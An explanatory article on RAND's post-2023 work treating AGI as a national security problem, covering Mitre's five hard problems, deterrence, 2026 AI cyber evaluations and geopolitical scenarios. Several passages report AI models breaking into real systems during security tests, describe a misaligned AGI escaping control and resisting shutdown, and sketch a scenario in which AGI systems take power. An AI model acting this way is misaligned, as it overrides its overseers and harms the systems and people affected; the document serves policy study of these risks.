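# RAND analyses since 2023 of artificial general intelligence as a national security problem

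## RAND's work on AGI and the ideas it draws on

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that studies public policy, mostly for government clients. Since 2023, some of its researchers and outside scholars they commissioned have studied how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could affect the security of states. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A government that expected AGI to give a rival great military or economic power might use force to stop that rival, and the most likely rivals, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. The researchers and scholars disagree about how likely such an attack is and what the United States should do to prevent it.

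AGI as a national security problem is close to subjects RAND has studied before. In the 1950s, its researchers developed the prisoner's dilemma, according to a RAND newsletter. In this thought experiment, each of two captured partners in crime gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both betray. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the dilemma to the United States and China.

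RAND's work on AGI took shape in 2023. In September, Jeff Alstott, then director of RAND's centre on technology and security policy, testified on advanced technologies before a Senate subcommittee. In December, RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd give the initiative's guiding question as how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They treat AGI as a technically credible possibility, without committing to when or whether it will arrive, and argue that a government that dismissed the possibility would have no ideas ready if AGI came. They also say that "debate and disagreement" drive the work, and the publications show this.

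By the end of 2025 RAND had turned the initiative into a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, although Mitre and Predd (2026) still spoke on behalf of an "initiative" in *The Geopolitics of AGI*, a February webinar. RAND lists Joel Predd as director of the centre, which is part of its Global and Emerging Risks division, along with centres on China and on American grand strategy. The centre publishes papers and a Substack newsletter and, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, has run hundreds of simulated crises.

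### How much weight the publications bear

RAND publishes this work in several forms, of which the research report is the most heavily checked. In one such report, Abraham and colleagues thank two named reviewers, one of them an economist and computer scientist at Northwestern University who had no part in the study. Such reviewers can establish that a conclusion follows from a model, but readers have to judge whether the model resembles Washington and Beijing.

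Most of the papers are argued essays in RAND's Expert Insights series, which RAND describes as perspectives on timely policy issues. One is Jim Mitre and Predd's 2025 paper on the five "hard national security problems" of AGI. The series has continued into 2026 with *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) and *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Such essays seldom contain new data, so their value depends on their reasoning. The same is true of the papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned jointly with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its editors corrected spelling and edited lightly for consistency, but otherwise printed the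 papers as submitted.

A working paper presents research at an earlier stage, for comment, so its conclusions are more provisional. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 study of preventive attack is a working paper. Congressional testimony gives one witness's judgement and usually summarizes research published elsewhere.

Reports on games need the most careful reading. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) draws on exercises in which participants worked out a response to an invented national security crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. A report on such an exercise is good evidence of how informed people reason about a problem they are given, but poor evidence of how likely the problem is, since the designers wrote the scenario. It is even weaker evidence of what a real president would do.

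RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) apply to a project from its start through the review of the finished product. They do not lead to a single RAND view, and papers in the same series contradict one another.

### Who pays, and who objects

RAND took in $469.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. About 71 per cent came from US federal agencies, and roughly a fifth from contributions and foundations. RAND begins its AGI work on its own initiative, without a government client, and relies on those contributions and operating income to fund it.

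The 2025 collection lists the donors and those who recommended donations: DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Longview and Open Philanthropy. Abraham and colleagues give the same list without Tallinn. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both draw on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

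Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) lists a $5.5 million gift to RAND in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists another $10.5 million that October. Open Philanthropy (2024) added $2.5 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2025) lists the same amount for May 2025. The gifts total $21 million in a little over two years, all for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. He put the money towards several programmes, including training in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security.

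Criticism began in December 2023, when Politico reported that RAND had played a central part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI while receiving money from Open Philanthropy. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) repeated the report and included a RAND spokesman's reply that the organisation exists to research important topics and share its work. Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 demanding documents. He cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, which RAND had played down as initial recommendations for some provisions. He also alleged personal and financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI.

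Parts of the letter are exaggerated or too broad. It calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it makes the complaint part of a wider charge of government censorship. But Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that in 2025 he moved the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The newspaper's own complaint is about Matheny's time in the White House, before he led RAND, and the newspaper concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

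RAND answers in the publications themselves that donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". None of these critics identifies an AGI paper whose conclusions a donor changed, and the collection that lists the donors includes an essay arguing that fear of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify panic. But RAND's assurance covers findings and recommendations, not the choice of subject. People worried about advanced AI gave money to RAND, which then studied advanced AI, and the assurance does not establish how much of this research would exist without them.

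### What the authors mean by AGI

The editors of the 2025 collection did not impose a definition of AGI, and the definitions contributors chose affect their arguments. Mitre and Predd describe AGI as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Abraham and colleagues define it as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. For their model, they also require AGI to be a discontinuous change from existing AI, with materially different payoffs. The jump in payoffs is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result.

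Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, uses a stricter definition in his chapter. Under it, AGI must perform a broad range of complex, important tasks better or more efficiently than people, and must also be able to improve itself and create new applications on its own. Enthusiasts expect self-improvement to bring explosive growth and transformed armies soon afterwards, so the definition already includes much of what a rival would fear.

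Sarah Kreps describes AGI as a system that reasons, learns and plans autonomously across several domains, especially under uncertainty. She calls it "cognitive infrastructure", which governments might use to predict the consequences of their own moves in a crisis. On this view, AGI could calm rivals as well as alarm them.

James Fearon, by contrast, defines AGI as broadly as he can. He counts any present or future capability of computers to do what until recently only humans could do, or what humans cannot do at all. This covers both today's language models and superintelligence. He chose a broad definition because he wants his claim that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence to hold for whichever version the reader has in mind. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks people use the term in too many ways for an argument to rest on it. He still uses it to predict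 a "digital-only" AGI, which excludes robotics and would satisfy almost any reasonable definition.

The meaning of "superintelligence" varies too. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr uses it for AI that performs thousands of functions as well as humans or, in some cases, dramatically better. Several of his colleagues would call that AGI. Fearon reserves "superintelligence" for AI that vastly exceeds human abilities.

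### Attack and deterrence

The rest of the vocabulary comes from the study of war. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to keep Iraq, which had no nuclear bomb, from getting one. Mueller deliberately uses the term loosely, for armed force or associated means such as cyberattack that weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict, whether or not they start a war. An attack on an AI project might mean firing missiles at a data centre, corrupting software or murdering a researcher. A proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening this kind of sabotage.

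A preemptive attacker strikes because it believes an enemy is about to attack and it has no time to wait. The textbook case is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, when Israeli leaders expected war within days. The distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks matters because a preventive attacker usually does have time to wait. Fearon and Brundage both use "preemptive" for action against a rival's AI progress that Mueller would call "preventive".

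A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an enemy's first attack to destroy the enemy's cities in return. The standard means is a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, hidden at sea. A splendid first strike is an attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. To carry one out against North Korea, the United States would have to destroy or disable every North Korean weapon able to reach a city, and a single missed launcher could destroy Seoul. Fearon's argument rests on the difficulty of such a strike and on the thesis of the nuclear revolution, that a state which can still destroy an attacker's cities is too dangerous to conquer, however weak its other forces are.

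Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack look likely to fail. A company that keeps copies of its model at several hardened sites gives a rival less reason to bomb any one of them. Deterrence by punishment leaves the target exposed but threatens retaliation, as when a government warns that it will answer a strike on its data centres with strikes on the attacker's. Punishment requires knowing who attacked. It is obvious who launched a missile, but a training run that fails because of tampered code may look like an accident, and Mueller considers limited or deniable attacks like this hard to deter by threatening retaliation. He adds inducements such as shared technology, which make not attacking more attractive.

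### When AGI might arrive

Forecasters disagree about how long governments have to prepare. Most of the papers date from 2025. In that September's collection, Mueller wrote that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and that economies and armies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had also published an early forecast in April 2025, the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had for years put the odds of AGI by 2028 at about even. These are forecasts of different things, but an AI that overtakes the best AI researchers comes close to the self-improving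 system in Mueller's definition. If the earlier dates are right, Mueller's estimate is several years too late. His argument about war would be less affected, because it depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on when it arrives, and a leader who expects a rival to reach AGI in 2027 has more reason for alarm than one who expects it in the 2030s. Fearon, whose own argument does not depend on dates, concedes that shorter timelines could be more destabilising because they raise the risk of a panicked response.

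## The five hard national security problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper on five "hard" problems that AGI poses for national security: wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, nonexperts empowered to develop weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability. They sorted the possible dangers by kind and did not try to forecast which would happen. Several later RAND papers start from theirs.

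Mitre presented the list to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel the following month, on 25 March. He runs RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division and, as a Pentagon official, was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. The senators had just come from a closed meeting with US Cyber Command and two Pentagon technology offices. According to The Washington Times (2025), Senator Mike Rounds left that meeting adamant that the Pentagon should start working with private AI developers immediately.

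Mitre (2025) opens *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* by asking what the US government would do if, in the next few years, a leading AI company announced that its next model could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers, "at the touch of a button". If the world has about 30 million programmers, the top 1 per cent number about 300,000, so the company would have more than three times as much elite programming talent as all other employers combined.

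Mitre expects such a model to disrupt the balance between cyber offence and defence, but he does not say which side would gain. A million programmers could search an enemy's software for flaws, or find and repair flaws in their own side's software. The attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, and hospitals and power companies can take months to install repairs that already exist. But the defender usually has the source code and can start work before the attacker does. In Mitre's example, a company makes the announcement. In a video that accompanies the testimony, he says one difficulty is that the government is not developing the technology itself, so officials could learn of the million programmers when everyone else does.

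### Wonder weapons

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", which "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike". The phrase adapts "splendid first strike" from nuclear strategy. Another example, which he gave in a June 2025 talk to Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Pentagon research programme, is a tool that accurately predicts the outcomes of complex scenarios. No such tools existed at the time, according to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

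The testimony does not spell out the steps in its cyber example, but they are easy to infer. The attacker's AI would search the software the enemy's cyber forces depend on, break in unnoticed and keep its access to every target until the day of the attack. It would then disable all the targets at once, because an attack on one would warn the rest. A defender with an equally capable AI would find and fix the same vulnerabilities, so the weapon's effectiveness depends on how far the attacker's AI is ahead of the defender's.

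Completely disabling an enemy's ability to retaliate would be difficult. Suppose the enemy could retaliate from 20 separate networks and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of disabling each. If those chances are independent, the probability of disabling all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance against each network, the strike would fail nearly one time in five. The attacker would also have to know that all 20 existed. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but an enemy's hackers might work from rented servers in a third country, or through access to the attacker's own power grid that they gained years before. A shared flaw would help the attacker most. If all 20 networks ran the same vulnerable software, one discovery could give the attacker access to all of them, and the chances would no longer be independent.

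Mitre expects a first-mover advantage of this kind to upset the military balance in key regions, create "a host of proliferation risks" and speed up the race. Cyber weapons have spread before. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which the US government blamed on North Korea, used a flaw that the National Security Agency (NSA) had found and kept to itself until someone stole and published its tool for exploiting it. The race would speed up because, if whoever comes first gets a decisive weapon, coming second is worth very little and neither side can risk slowing down.

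### How close AI had come by December 2026

The splendid first cyber strike was a thought experiment when Mitre testified, but by the end of 2026 there was some evidence bearing on it.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for the hardest, Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in.

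*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer".

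This is the closest thing yet to Mitre's million programmers. At the median price, a thousand such intrusions would cost $168,000 in computing, a price no human team could match. But the models had help that a real attacker would lack. The institute switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. One company network is also a much smaller target than a country's cyber forces, whose staff would notice machines failing and respond.

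The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39 per cent success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. A 39 per cent success rate would be very useful to a criminal who can choose among thousands of victims, but useless to an attacker who has to disable every means of retaliation.

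Cryptography comes closer to Mitre's idea, because a single flaw can affect everyone. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, so a shortcut through one of those problems would weaken every system that relies on it. If only one state had a good enough shortcut, it could read a rival's messages and might forge the signatures that computers use to recognise genuine software updates.

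On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whom the government had briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Most secure websites have long depended on these two families of encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes both Prince and the NSA, which called the discoveries, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, "a significant threat".

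A weakness is still some way short of a break, and the two companies see no immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that on 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies had ruled out an "immediate and widespread threat". The remedy is to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers and which the companies say rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Even a complete break would mainly help a state gather intelligence. The state could read an enemy's plans and perhaps get into some of its computers, but the enemy would still have its missiles, its ships and most of its hackers.

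New standards, however, do not protect messages that someone copied years ago, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, adds that researchers expect the attacks to improve. Anyone who can exploit the weaknesses before everyone else has changed standards would have a real advantage until then.

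How long an advantage in this field lasts matters as much as its size. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, and they point out that there are also laboratories outside the United States. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the AI Security Institute found earlier in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were among the open models that had caught up with older closed ones. The institute cautions that its measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that came later in the year.

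If a lead lasts only a few months, a wonder weapon is worth less, because the rival will soon have the same capability and be able to defend against it. But a government that believed it held a decisive weapon would also feel pressure to use it before the lead ended, and a rival that suspected this would have a reason to act even sooner.

Outside the laboratory, attackers have so far used AI to do familiar things faster. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects the balance to favour attackers for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. If Chismon is right, Mitre's forecast of a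 disrupted balance is coming true through many ordinary intrusions rather than one decisive attack.

### Shifting power, malicious mentors and escaped machines

Mitre's second problem is a systemic shift, in which AGI might change what makes a state powerful without any decisive blow. He argues that the winners would be the states that adopted AGI best, even if others had it first. He bases this on Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a history of how armed forces take up new technology. Britain, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies used it far more effectively.

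Mitre names several contests in which AGI could change the balance, including hiding forces against finding them, a few precise weapons against many cheap ones, and central command against command by officers on the spot. Other RAND authors have since worked out how such contests might go. The list's distinction between systemic shifts and wonder weapons matters because they call for different policies. A government that fears a wonder weapon wants its laboratories to finish first. One that expects a systemic shift should care more about whether its army can buy, test and trust the new systems, because a laboratory's six-month lead would not help an army that takes ten years to buy software.

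The problem of empowered nonexperts has little to do with rival states. Mitre imagines AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains, step by step, how to make a dangerous weapon and answers questions when the user gets stuck. The paper focuses on weapons of mass destruction, while to a subcommittee on cybersecurity he spoke of virulent malware. He concedes that building a weapon of mass destruction takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. But he thinks those barriers are falling too, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as explaining them, could do some of the work. Malware needs no materials, so the problem should appear first in cyberspace. The attacks that the NCSC described, which combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, fit this problem much better than the wonder weapon problem.

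With artificial entities, the danger comes from the AI itself. Mitre describes an AGI with advanced programming skills that manages to "break out of the box" and act across the internet beyond anyone's control. Such a system might be misaligned, meaning it operates in ways its designers and operators did not intend. In the extreme case, its objectives would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

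Part of this has happened. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, AI models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real systems while undergoing security tests. They mostly used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords. This falls far short of a model resisting its own shutdown, but containment did fail at four of the largest AI companies. Such failures also matter for relations between states. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese government network by mistake, Beijing would have to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or a deliberate attack disguised as one.

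### Instability

The last problem arises from how states respond to the prospect of the other four. Mitre warns that as countries and companies race for AGI, the quest for superiority may bring on a conflict instead of deterring one. He writes that nations' perceptions of whether AGI is feasible, and of how large a first-mover advantage it would give, "could become as critical as the technology itself". Whether a government risks acting depends on what it thinks its rival can do and intends to do. Mitre fears that misjudgements, like those people feared in the Cold War, could lead to "preemptive strategies or arms buildups".

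A government has to decide whether to act before it knows if a rival's AGI will be decisive. It weighs what it would lose by acting now against what it would lose if the AGI did prove decisive, weighting the second loss by how likely it thinks that outcome is. Because nobody knows the true likelihood, the decision rests on the government's belief, and a false belief that a rival is about to gain a wonder weapon can be as dangerous as a true one.

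Both outcomes that concern Mitre have precedents. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States sped up its own programme. Satellite photographs later showed only a handful of Soviet launchers. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had.

AGI would be harder to judge than missiles or chemical plants. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the software inside can do, and even the developers learn that only by testing. De Zoete's institute built Zero Energy, reviewed it with the country's cyber agency and still misjudged how long it would hold out. Companies also have reason to exaggerate their progress to investors, and foreign intelligence services read the same announcements. Underestimates are dangerous too, because a capability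 will not deter a rival that does not believe it exists.

A small example came in the first days of December 2026, when US agencies jointly denied any immediate and widespread threat to encryption on the same day that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their change of standards. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that real weaknesses existed. The two positions are compatible, but Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings had already unsettled the markets, and that the government and the laboratories had to coordinate to calm them.

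Officials in Beijing had less information than the Americans who misread their own government. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses and were keeping their methods from everyone else, so Beijing could not tell whether the Americans could now read its messages. According to Martin's September report, the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official had already voiced worries about frontier AI similar to those of Western agencies. Nothing suggests that China came close to using force over the discoveries, but the episode shows that a real but limited advance can quickly look larger to outsiders, who have little ability to check.

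### Where nuclear weapons come into it

Mitre refers to nuclear weapons in the testimony only as a comparison. The race for AGI might create tensions "reminiscent of the nuclear arms race", and miscalculation might resemble what people feared in the Cold War. He does not discuss whether a government that expected to lose the race might threaten or carry out a nuclear strike to stop the winner. Nor does he say what a "preemptive strategy" would involve. It might mean sabotage, bombing or something worse, and he does not estimate how likely each is.

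Mitre's main example, the splendid first cyber strike, also does not extend to nuclear forces, because it disables only the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. A country that lost all its hackers and servers might still have nuclear-armed submarines at sea. To be decisive against such a country, the cyber strike would have to reach the warning systems and communications through which leaders order a nuclear launch, and Mitre does not say that it could. The contest between hiders and finders raises the same issue, because an AGI that could find submarines would threaten a country's secure second strike. Mitre mentions the contest but does not draw that conclusion.

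Mitre does not mention nuclear threats, and the omission weakens the framework where the stakes are highest. Whether a wonder weapon would give the United States or China a decisive advantage over the other depends on what it could do to the other's nuclear forces. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, rejects wonder weapons and systemic shifts as serious problems on this ground. But a three-page statement to a subcommittee on cybersecurity could hardly cover everything, and the instability problem leaves room for nuclear threats.

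### Using the list to test a strategy

The Pentagon was beginning work on a new National Defense Strategy, and Mitre suggested that the five problems could serve as "a rubric" for judging how well the strategy dealt with AGI, by asking what it would do about each one. Checking all five is useful because progress on one problem may undermine progress on another, a point he stressed in his June talk, according to SMA.

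A crash programme to build AGI before China does would improve the odds of owning any wonder weapon, or at least of not facing one. It would help much less with systemic shifts, which depend on how well a country adopts AGI. Engineers in a hurry would have less time to check that the system stayed under control, and a rival watching the programme would have more reason for alarm. Publishing the best models openly would have nearly the reverse effects. No country would fear another's monopoly, but anyone with a computer could download a model that acts as a malicious mentor. The secrecy of Anthropic and OpenAI involves a similar trade-off. Withholding their methods makes it harder for criminals to attack encryption, but it also leaves foreign governments unsure what the companies can do.

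In the video, Mitre advises the government to understand the technology, experiment with military uses of it, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and prepare plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. Looking for a wonder weapon is prudent if one might exist, but the search would alarm a rival that learned of it. Mitre does not say how the government could pursue the search while avoiding that alarm.

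The rubric is better at identifying a strategy's drawbacks than at weighing them, because Mitre assigns the five problems neither probabilities nor weights. Someone who fears Chinese domination and someone who fears runaway machines could therefore apply it to the same strategy and reach opposite conclusions. But both would have to acknowledge the problems their preferred strategy made worse, which advocates of racing and advocates of restraint tend to leave out.

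In August 2025, two other RAND researchers, Michael Chase and William Marcellino, examined whether each of the five problems pushes the United States and China towards conflict, competition or cooperation. They accept that the risk of conflict could rise if either country achieved AGI, and they worry that misunderstandings could lead to a war neither side wants. But they also see incentives for the two countries to reduce the risks together, and conclude that some cooperation would probably leave both better off than none.

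Their question is a useful addition because the answer varies by problem. A wonder weapon is valuable only to a country whose rival lacks it, so the prospect of one gives neither side much reason to share anything. A terrorist with an engineered virus, or an AI that nobody can switch off, would threaten Chinese and Americans alike. Instability is a harder case because both governments would be safer if each knew more about what the other could do, yet each has secrets it regards as its advantage. Chase and Marcellino do not expect common interests alone to produce agreements. They argue that cooperation would take deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomacy, and that it would have to begin between governments that suspect each other's motives.

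Matan Chorev and Predd (2025) made the case for planning to a wider audience in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They observe that national security leaders rarely choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001 overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab uprisings drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a "stable and predictable" relationship with Moscow. They argue that in each case policymakers could see many of the underlying forces but had mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms the crisis might take.

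Chorev and Predd expect AI to be more disruptive than any of these, possibly within the decade. The essay's title is more alarming than its argument, which readers can accept without believing the worst. Chorev and Predd say that nobody can know the course AI will take, and they want officials to debate rival strategies "with humility and caution". They advise sceptics and enthusiasts alike to work out the trade-offs now and take the practical steps already available, and predict that some measures that look unnecessary today will later seem urgent and obvious.

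The encryption scare bore out that prediction about 16 months later. In 2024, the US standards agency had issued its first post-quantum standards to protect against quantum computers that could break existing codes, though nobody had yet built one. When AI found weaknesses in the older mathematics instead, the replacement standards were ready, and the government had to get people to adopt them quickly.

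## How AGI could shift the balance of power between states

RAND researchers were writing about systemic shifts in power before Mitre and Predd introduced the term. A month before RAND launched its AGI initiative, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI and Geopolitics* how AI might cause nations to rise or fall. They wrote four short scenarios that differ in who controls the technology, and discussed them with technologists, policymakers and scholars. In the first, American companies keep control and Washington barely regulates them. In the second, the US government takes over AI development, much as it ran the Manhattan Project, and other governments start their own programmes because they fear falling behind. In the third, Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research academy announce a breakthrough that surprises the West. In the fourth, an international consortium of governments, companies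 and universities develops AI together.

None of the four scenarios includes an attack. The government takeover could start an arms race, and the Chinese breakthrough alarms American leaders, who expect it to give China a military advantage. Pavel and colleagues do not discuss how those leaders might respond.

The experts RAND consulted agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major advance in AI, because the United States was better at encouraging private innovation. But China had a record of refining technology that others had invented, and might do better at building AI into its workplaces and weapons. On this view, the United States could invent AGI first and still lose power relative to China.

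### Eight possible futures

In July 2025, Pavel and Ke returned to the subject with a partly new team in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They assume that it is possible and will transform societies, and describe eight worlds that might follow.

The RAND researchers took their approach from assumption-based planning, in which planners list the assumptions behind a plan and look for early signs that one of them is failing. They reviewed the literature, drafted a set of scenarios, and revised it after interviewing 26 people for about an hour each, including AI researchers, writers on geopolitics and former policymakers. They chose the eight scenarios for the size of their effects and not for their likelihood, so the inclusion of one war does not imply a one-in-eight chance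 of war.

The scenarios vary by how centralised AGI development is and who gains. Either one actor leads or several race closely. The United States gains, its adversaries gain, neither gains, or nobody gains because development stops. Together, these possibilities give eight combinations.

| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Who gains | Part played by force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | The United States and its allies | None, though the allies deny rivals chips and data |
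| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, about level | China, because the United States loses its edge | Danger of war over Taiwan or the South China Sea |
| The Wild Frontier | Almost anyone | Companies, criminals and other nonstate actors | Possible attacks by hostile states, criminals and radicals |
| The Corked Bottle | Several countries, under a treaty | Nobody, because the treaty restricts AGI | None in reaching the treaty, but mutual suspicion could end in war |
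| The New '90s | The United States | The United States | None; rivals are too weak to challenge it |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China | China | Repression at home, but no war |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | The AGI systems themselves | AGI systems take power, perhaps helped by armies' reliance on them |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States leads | Nobody, because war halts development | China acts to reverse the American lead |

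The United States and China risk war in three of these worlds. In The Corked Bottle, both countries sign a treaty after an AI disaster but keep developing AGI, and each suspects the other of cheating because inspections are patchy. Pavel and colleagues describe the standoff as stable for the time being but "perennially on the verge of tipping into mutual destruction". In Cold War 2, the countries are evenly matched. Each fills the disputed waters around China with autonomous ships, aircraft and submarines, and a chance encounter could escalate into a war neither government wants. Pavel and colleagues suggest that more openness about AGI development and informal talks between experts outside government would help.

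Mushroom Cloud Computing is the only one of the eight scenarios in which force stops AGI. China's leaders see the American lead in AI growing and believe that whoever reaches AGI first will stay ahead. They also fear that American restrictions on advanced chips will severely damage their economy and weaken their hold on power. They respond by stepping up their efforts to control Taiwan, perhaps with threats of military action, and the conflict could then "spiral out of control". Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so taking or blockading the island would also deny them to American AI companies.

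Nobody uses a nuclear weapon in the scenario, despite its name. Pavel and colleagues say that China's nuclear weapons, which Japan lacked in 1941, are a reason for caution. They add that this reason might not be enough if Chinese leaders thought AGI would decide their country's long-term power. They also cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as evidence that states take serious risks to keep dangerous technology from rivals. But neither Iraq nor Iran could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence about what a government would risk against the United States.

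The New '90s begins from much the same position as Mushroom Cloud Computing. The United States is more than a year ahead in AGI, possibly because its export controls have kept China from collecting enough computing power. The controls lead to American dominance and peace in The New '90s, but help cause a war in Mushroom Cloud Computing. The outcomes differ because Pavel and colleagues stipulate in The New '90s that adversaries have become too weak to challenge American leadership. But China would have its nuclear missiles throughout, and it would go through a period when it was falling behind but could still fight. The scenario does not explain what would keep China from acting during that period, which an American official hoping for this outcome would need to know.

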